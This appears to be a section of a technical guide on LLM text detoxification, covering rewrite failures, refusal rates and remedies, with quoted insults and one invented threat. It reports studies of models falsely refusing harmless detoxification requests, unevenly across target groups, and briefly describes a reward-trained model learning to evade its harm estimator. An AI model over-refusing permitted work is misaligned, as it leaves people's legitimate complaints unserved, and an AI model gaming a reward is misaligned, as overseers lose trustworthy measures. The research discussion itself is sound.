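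In *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) describe three ways a full rewrite can depart from its source. They trained their model on comments from news sites without pairs of toxic and civil sentences, so it had no examples showing what a rewrite should keep.

In a position reversal, the rewrite shifts the opinion the comment expresses. One rewrite changed "the most idiotic post i have ever read" to "the most important thing i have read on this thread". Laugier and colleagues think this happened because toxic comments in the training data tended to be negative and civil ones positive, so the model learned to make comments supportive instead of polite.

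In a hallucination, the rewrite contains fluent but unrelated content. For example, the complaint that half of teachers "don't have any f\*cks to give" became a statement that half of them "don't have a phd in anything". In an unnecessary addition, which is less serious, the rewrite stays on the subject but continues after the message is complete.

Laugier and colleagues read the rewrites of 100 randomly chosen comments. They found hallucinations in 34% and unnecessary additions in 17%, and a rewrite could contain both. Hallucinations were more common in rewrites of longer comments. They didn't count position reversals.

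Newer models still add content, though rarely anything as strange as the sentence about teachers. In *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote Arabic posts, and annotators found new content in 12% to 25% of the outputs, depending on the model and the variety of Arabic. The rates were highest when GPT-5 rewrote posts into regional dialects, which required translating as well as detoxifying. For rewrites into Modern Standard Arabic, the rates were 13% for GPT-5 and 12% for Gemini.

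### Texts with nothing to preserve

Some texts contain only contempt, so a local edit leaves the contempt in place and a full rewrite has no other content to preserve. Systems often substitute a milder insult. *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. "He is a f\*cking parasite" became "he is a bad person", which was also the human reference, and GPT-4.1-mini rewrote a vulgar insult as "what a terrible person you are!" The paper presents these as reasonable outputs that the automatic scores underrated. That is fair if the task is to remove vulgar words, but neither the sources nor the rewrites mention what the person did, so the rewrites still express only a low opinion of someone.

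#### How common such texts are

A figure from Laugier and colleagues looks like an answer. They asked five crowd workers to rewrite each of 500 toxic sentences, and only 427 of the 2,500 answers, or 17.1%, contained a rewrite that differed from the original and that the worker hadn't marked as impossible. It would be wrong to conclude that 83% of toxic sentences can't be detoxified, because Laugier and colleagues name two causes for the low yield:

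- Some comments consist entirely of insults, threats or attacks on someone's identity, and can't be reworded to make a constructive point.
- Crowd workers' rewrites are hard to check with test questions, and the workers had little incentive to do the job well.

The paper doesn't report how much each cause contributed. One worker rewrote "you will go down as being the most incompetent buffoon ever elected, congrats!" as "you could find out more about it." A careful writer could have kept the original's judgement of a politician's competence, so this failure came from the worker rather than the sentence. The sample was also unusually harsh, since a classifier had scored every sentence above 0.9 for toxicity.

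#### Warning that the meaning has changed

Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, built a system, DetoxLLM, that doesn't refuse such texts but warns about them. It works in three steps:

1. A language model explains why the text is toxic.
2. The model writes a non-toxic version, even if this means changing the message.
3. A separate classifier compares the two texts. If it decides that they don't mean the same thing, the user sees a warning.

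To test the classifier, Khondaker and colleagues combined human rewrites from ParaDetox with DetoxLLM's rewrites of sentences that people had judged impossible to detoxify. It correctly classified whether the rewrite kept the original meaning in 82.7% of the pairs. The best classifier trained on ordinary paraphrases reached 79.3%, and several others were no more accurate than guessing. The test may have been easier than real use, because all the pairs with the same meaning came from people and all the others from a model. ParaDetox's human rewrites often change only a few words, so a classifier could have scored well partly by detecting how much the wording had changed.

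The warning detects over-modification but not euphemistic substitution. The rewrite "The new tenants are lazy undesirables" means nearly the same as its source, so it would probably appear without a warning, while a good rewrite that removes the contempt might trigger one. Builders who use this method therefore also need to check for remaining contempt, and shouldn't treat a warning as proof that a rewrite is bad.

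#### Selecting texts in advance

A system can also try to recognise these texts before rewriting them. De Ruvo, Muti and colleagues (2025), in *DETOXIFY-IT*, faced this problem when they built a set of 600 Italian posts with human rewrites. Two-thirds were tweets from collections about hatred of women and of LGBTQIA+ people, and the rest were Wikipedia comments. Labels such as "hateful" didn't show which tweets could be detoxified, so they used scores from Perspective. They kept a tweet only if it had:

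- a toxicity score between 0.15 and 0.7
- a score of at most 0.5 for attacking someone's identity
- a score of at most 0.2 for threats
- between 5 and 30 words

They also dropped tweets labelled as sexual harassment, dominance or discredit in the misogyny collection, because they considered these tweets too hateful to detoxify. Finally, they checked the selection by hand.

The limits on threats and identity attacks were set to remove the highest 10% of scores, so they don't mark a natural boundary between texts that can and can't be detoxified. A deployed system that copied them could wrongly accept a polite sentence that condemns a whole group, and wrongly reject an angry but detailed complaint because of its swearing.

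De Ruvo and colleagues tested language models with a simpler method that builders can adopt more easily. Their prompt tells the model to decide first whether the text can be made less toxic without changing its meaning, and to rewrite it only if the answer is "yes". They don't report how often the models answered "no" or whether those answers were right. Another problem is that replacing a slur with a milder insult would count as making the text "less toxic". A better question would be "If you removed the contempt, would any claim, request or report of an event remain?"

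### When models refuse too often

A model that is allowed to decline may decline texts it could have repaired. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) instructed nine language models to detoxify texts from three English collections of toxic text while preserving each text's meaning. They counted an output as a refusal if the model declined or added moral advice to the rewrite.

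Refusal rates ranged from about 3%, for Qwen3 30B on a collection of tweets, to about 32%, for Mixtral on HateXplain. The collection mattered as much as the model, since Mixtral refused less than 4% of the texts from ParaDetox. Larger models weren't consistently better. All nine models are now old, so builders should measure the rate for the model they use.

Im and colleagues then compared the groups that the refused texts targeted with the groups in the collections as a whole. For each category they calculated

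R = (share of the refused texts) / (share of all texts)

so R is above 1 when models refuse a category more often than its frequency would predict. It averaged 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. If texts about nationality made up 10% of a collection (an invented figure), they would make up about 16% of the refusals.

These figures probably overstate the number of mistakes. Im and colleagues call every refusal "false" because the request to detoxify is harmless, whatever the text contains. But if a text has nothing worth keeping, declining to rewrite it is the right result, even if the model declined for another reason. The refused texts generally had higher toxicity scores than the collections they came from, and only about 20% of those from HateXplain contained a swear word. This suggests that many were hateful in content,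 not just in wording, which could also explain some of the imbalance between groups.

The unevenness still matters in the running example, because a slur against immigrants probably falls under nationality. Suppose someone writes "My landlord called me a [slur] and won't fix the f\*\*\*ing heating". The message contains two serious complaints, and a system that refuses to rewrite it fails the person the slur was aimed at.

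A builder can limit this by having the system record a reason whenever it doesn't rewrite a text. If the model gives only a standard apology, rather than a judgement about the text such as "nothing remains without the contempt", the system should try again or send the text to a human reviewer. People should also read a sample of the unrewritten texts for each target group to see whether some groups lose more legitimate complaints than others. A low refusal rate isn't necessarily a good sign, because the model may be missing offensive content. GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of Chinese texts, and Im and colleagues suspect that models often fail to notice such content in Chinese.

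### When to delete, warn or return the text

Deleting the offensive words is the best option when the remaining sentence is grammatical, keeps the message and demeans nobody. The system has to check what remains, because deletion can leave another insult from the original text in place.

A warning is useful when the rewrite is acceptable but may have changed the message, and only if the author sees the warning before publication. It should state the specific change, for example "This version no longer accuses anyone of lying," because a general notice that the meaning may differ leaves the author to find the difference.

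The system should return a text to its author when removing the contempt would leave nothing, or when repeated attempts to rewrite it have failed. Leaving the wording to the author fits El Attar and colleagues' aim of suggesting wordings rather than enforcing corrections.

Some texts need a stronger response than a rewrite. *Demarked* (2024) proposes grading abusive messages by severity, target, context and legal status, and choosing among detoxification, counterspeech (answering hateful speech with arguments), blocking, and intervention by people or the authorities. De Ruvo and colleagues think counterspeech is often the most effective response to severe hate, and that detoxification is better suited to profanity. Threats are the clearest case for not rewriting. El-Haj warns that detoxification can remove evidence of abuse, and a softened threat could make it harder for the target to recognise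 the danger or prove it later.

### Remedies, in the order to try them

When a system keeps producing milder insults from texts that do contain a message, its builder can change how it rewrites them. The changes below start with those that are easy to make and undo and end with those that require retraining. None of the studies cited here measured whether its method reduces euphemistic substitution, so all the evidence is indirect.

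#### Recast the insult as criticism of conduct

An insult often expresses annoyance about something a person did, and a rewrite can keep the annoyance but direct it at the action. In an example from El-Haj, the Arabic for "No, you are the dog, you pig" becomes "No, rather, you are the one behaving in an unacceptable manner."

El-Haj's collection contains 84,000 rewrites of 10,500 posts. Its examples show that a repair and a milder insult can differ only slightly. The translations here are approximate.

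| Source | Rewrite that still demeans | Rewrite that criticises conduct |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a worthless person" | "You are a superficial person" | "Your behaviour is superficial and disappointing" |
| "Donkeys" | "People who lack the minimum of awareness and understanding" | "Your behaviour is unacceptable and disappointing" |

GPT-5 wrote all four rewrites, the demeaning ones in Modern Standard Arabic and the others in Gulf Arabic, so a builder can't rely on it to produce the better kind without specific instructions. El-Haj instructed the models to remove insults, slurs and dehumanising language while preserving the target, stance and criticism, but didn't tell them to criticise conduct.

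Three annotators checked the rewrites of 300 posts and found that they removed the offence in 87% to 93% of cases and preserved the meaning in 86% to 93%. The annotators judged offence by whether harmful language was gone, so a rewrite that still demeaned someone, such as "You are a superficial person", could have counted as a success.

Recasting works poorly for insults to whole groups, because a group has no single behaviour to criticise. In one version, Gemini turned "Atheists are cows" into a statement that atheists are deficient in their thinking, which is more formal but just as contemptuous. Recasting can also lead a model to invent behaviour. "Your behaviour is unacceptable" is vague enough to be fairly safe, but "You never listen" would need support from the source or the conversation.

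The examples show that recasting is possible. As a deliberate instruction, compared with rewriting in the usual way, it is untested.

#### Run a second pass

A second pass changes only the outputs that failed a check, so it can't make the good ones worse. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how to run one. Its language model writes three versions of each sentence: a local edit, a version in a firmer but civil tone, and a broader paraphrase. Three separate critics then score each version for toxicity, preservation of meaning and fluency. The system doesn't show the critics which instruction produced each version.

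The system first discards any version with S below 0.72 or F below 0.70. It ranks the others by

U = 0.55(1 − T) + 0.30S + 0.15F

If no version reaches both minimums, the system accepts none of them. If the best version still contains toxic words, the model tries once to repair them, and the system keeps the repair only if it is an improvement.

On 100 test sentences, this single repair had a higher joint score than repeated rounds of criticism and rewriting (0.66 against 0.61) and needed 28% fewer requests to the model. A later round could undo an earlier improvement, and in one case the toxicity score rose from 0.08 after the first round to 0.78 after the second. Lai-Lopez and colleagues also built a system that rewrites a sentence again when a classifier flags it. They reached their highest STA, 0.922, with some loss of similarity, but they had also changed other parts of the system.

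Wang's evaluation can't detect milder insults because it counts a rewrite as non-toxic if it contains no word from a fixed list, and its other scores reward overlap with a human rewrite and tidy text. The formula for U has the same weakness unless the toxicity critic detects contempt. With invented scores of S = 0.92, F = 0.95 and T = 0.10, "lazy undesirables" gets 0.91, while "The new tenants are lazy", with S = 0.80 and the same F and T, gets only 0.88. If the critic detects the contempt in "lazy undesirables" and raises its T to 0.80, its score falls to 0.53.

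A builder should therefore ask whether the first rewrite still expresses contempt and, if it does, run a second pass that tells the model which phrase failed and why, then stop after that one repair. Wang's results give some support for the limit of one repair, but using this question to trigger the second pass is untested.

#### Tell the model to remove the demeaning claim

If the second pass often has to fix the same problem, the builder needs to change the main instruction. This step comes later because a new instruction affects every output, including those that were already good, so the builder has to repeat the whole evaluation.

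Naming the offensive words in the prompt doesn't ensure a cleaner rewrite. El Attar and colleagues used a word list to find each text's offensive words, then added those words to the prompt with an instruction to remove them but keep the meaning and style similar. Across 15 languages, this raised GPT-4.1-mini's average joint score from 0.33 to 0.41. Similarity rose from 0.74 to 0.85, but STA fell from 0.82 to 0.74, so the outputs were closer to the source but less clean. The older GPT-3.5-turbo improved on both scores. A capable model may treat the listed words as the only ones that need changing.

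Longer lists of prohibitions have a different problem. Like the prompt that Yu and colleagues used, they may not settle what takes priority when the viewpoint to be preserved is itself derogatory. An instruction that does might read:

> Keep what the author reports, asks for or objects to. Remove any suggestion that a person or group is inferior, contemptible or unwanted, even if the suggestion is part of the author's opinion. Don't replace an insult with a milder one. Don't add facts. If nothing would remain, answer "no rewrite".

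This wording is untested. A developer can compare it with the existing prompt on the same texts and count instances of both remaining contempt and added claims, because an instruction that reduces one may increase the other.

#### Filter the training pairs

Developers can remove training pairs in which the rewrite still demeans the target. Khondaker and colleagues filtered their pairs with six classifiers, each trained on a different collection of toxic text. They kept a pair only if at least one classifier labeled the source toxic and all six labeled the rewrite non-toxic, which removed about 28% of the pairs.

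Requiring six classifiers to agree is stricter than relying on one, but it still lets through insults that all six miss. A filter for milder insults has to compare the source with the rewrite to check whether the same contempt remains. It should also cover pairs written by people, since a human reference can be a euphemism such as "he is a bad person".

Two classifiers rated rewrites of implicit hate speech from Khondaker and colleagues' models as less toxic than those from a model trained on ParaDetox. The researchers didn't train a version on unfiltered pairs, so the filter's contribution is unknown. Filtering specifically for milder insults is untested.

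#### Add a penalty for residual harm to the reward

The last remedy is for systems that learn from a reward. As the earlier example showed, a reward that adds a classifier's score to a similarity score can favour "lazy undesirables". The builder could subtract a penalty:

R = λ · NonToxic + Sim − μ · Harm

Harm is the estimated probability that the rewrite still demeans the original target, and μ sets the size of the penalty. The table uses the invented rewards from the earlier example, where λ = 1, and adds invented values for Harm.

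| Rewrite | Reward without penalty | Harm | μ = 1 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lazy [slur]s" (unchanged) | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | −2.95 |
| "lazy undesirables" | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.93 | −1.47 |
| "The new tenants are lazy" | 1.70 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| "skip their share of the cleaning" | 1.54 | 0.05 | 1.49 | 1.34 |

A moderate penalty ranks the milder insult well below "The new tenants are lazy". With these figures, a penalty above μ = 3.2 is too large and ranks the invented complaint about cleaning first, because that complaint is slightly less rude. Developers who raise the penalty should therefore also penalize claims that the source doesn't support.

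This remedy is untested, and it carries a risk that the others mostly avoid. During training, the model tries many wordings and learns which ones the harm estimator misses. Estimated harm could then fall steadily while the model moves from "undesirables" to condescension that the estimator can't detect. Human annotators and a different model from the one that supplied the penalty should judge the results.

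### A decision procedure

The following steps combine the choice of method with the checks. No one has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Write down what the author reports, asks for or objects to, apart from any contempt. If nothing remains, don't rewrite the text. If it contains a threat, send it unchanged to a human moderator.
2. See whether deleting the offensive words, or replacing a slur with a pronoun or a plain description such as "the people upstairs", would leave a sentence that demeans nobody. If so, make that local edit.
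3. Otherwise, write a full version of what remains, using only facts from the source or the conversation.
4. Check whether the result still expresses contempt for the original target, and whether it adds, drops or reverses a claim.
5. If it fails, try one repair that addresses the specific fault. If that fails too, don't rewrite the text.
6. Apply the acceptance rule for the intended use.

For "The new tenants are lazy [slur]s", the first step leaves the complaint that the tenants are lazy, which has little substance but concerns how they behave. At the second step, deleting the slur gives "The new tenants are lazy". This is rude, but the platform in the example allows ordinary rudeness, and the sentence no longer demeans immigrants. It also passes the fourth step because it adds nothing and keeps the complaint intact.

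The acceptance rules then allow the sentence as a suggestion or in a training pair, but not as an automatic edit or a chatbot's reply.

Small changes to the source lead to different decisions. These examples are invented.

| Source | What remains | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "The new tenants are [slur]s." | nothing | no rewrite |
| "The [slur]s upstairs left their f\*\*\*ing rubbish on the stairs again." | a complaint about rubbish | local edit: "The people upstairs left their rubbish on the stairs again." |
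| "Only a [slur] would leave rubbish on the stairs." | an objection to leaving rubbish | full rewrite: "It's inconsiderate to leave rubbish on the stairs." |
| "Get out by Friday, [slur], or I'll burn your door down." | a threat | no rewrite, and a human moderator sees the original |

In the third example, a local edit would give "Only an immigrant would leave rubbish on the stairs", which removes the slur but keeps the stereotype.

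Earlier messages can also change the decision. If the same user had already written that the new tenants never take their turn on the cleaning rota, "The new tenants skip their share of the cleaning" would no longer be a guess, and it would be a better suggestion than "The new tenants are lazy" because the tenants could reply to it.
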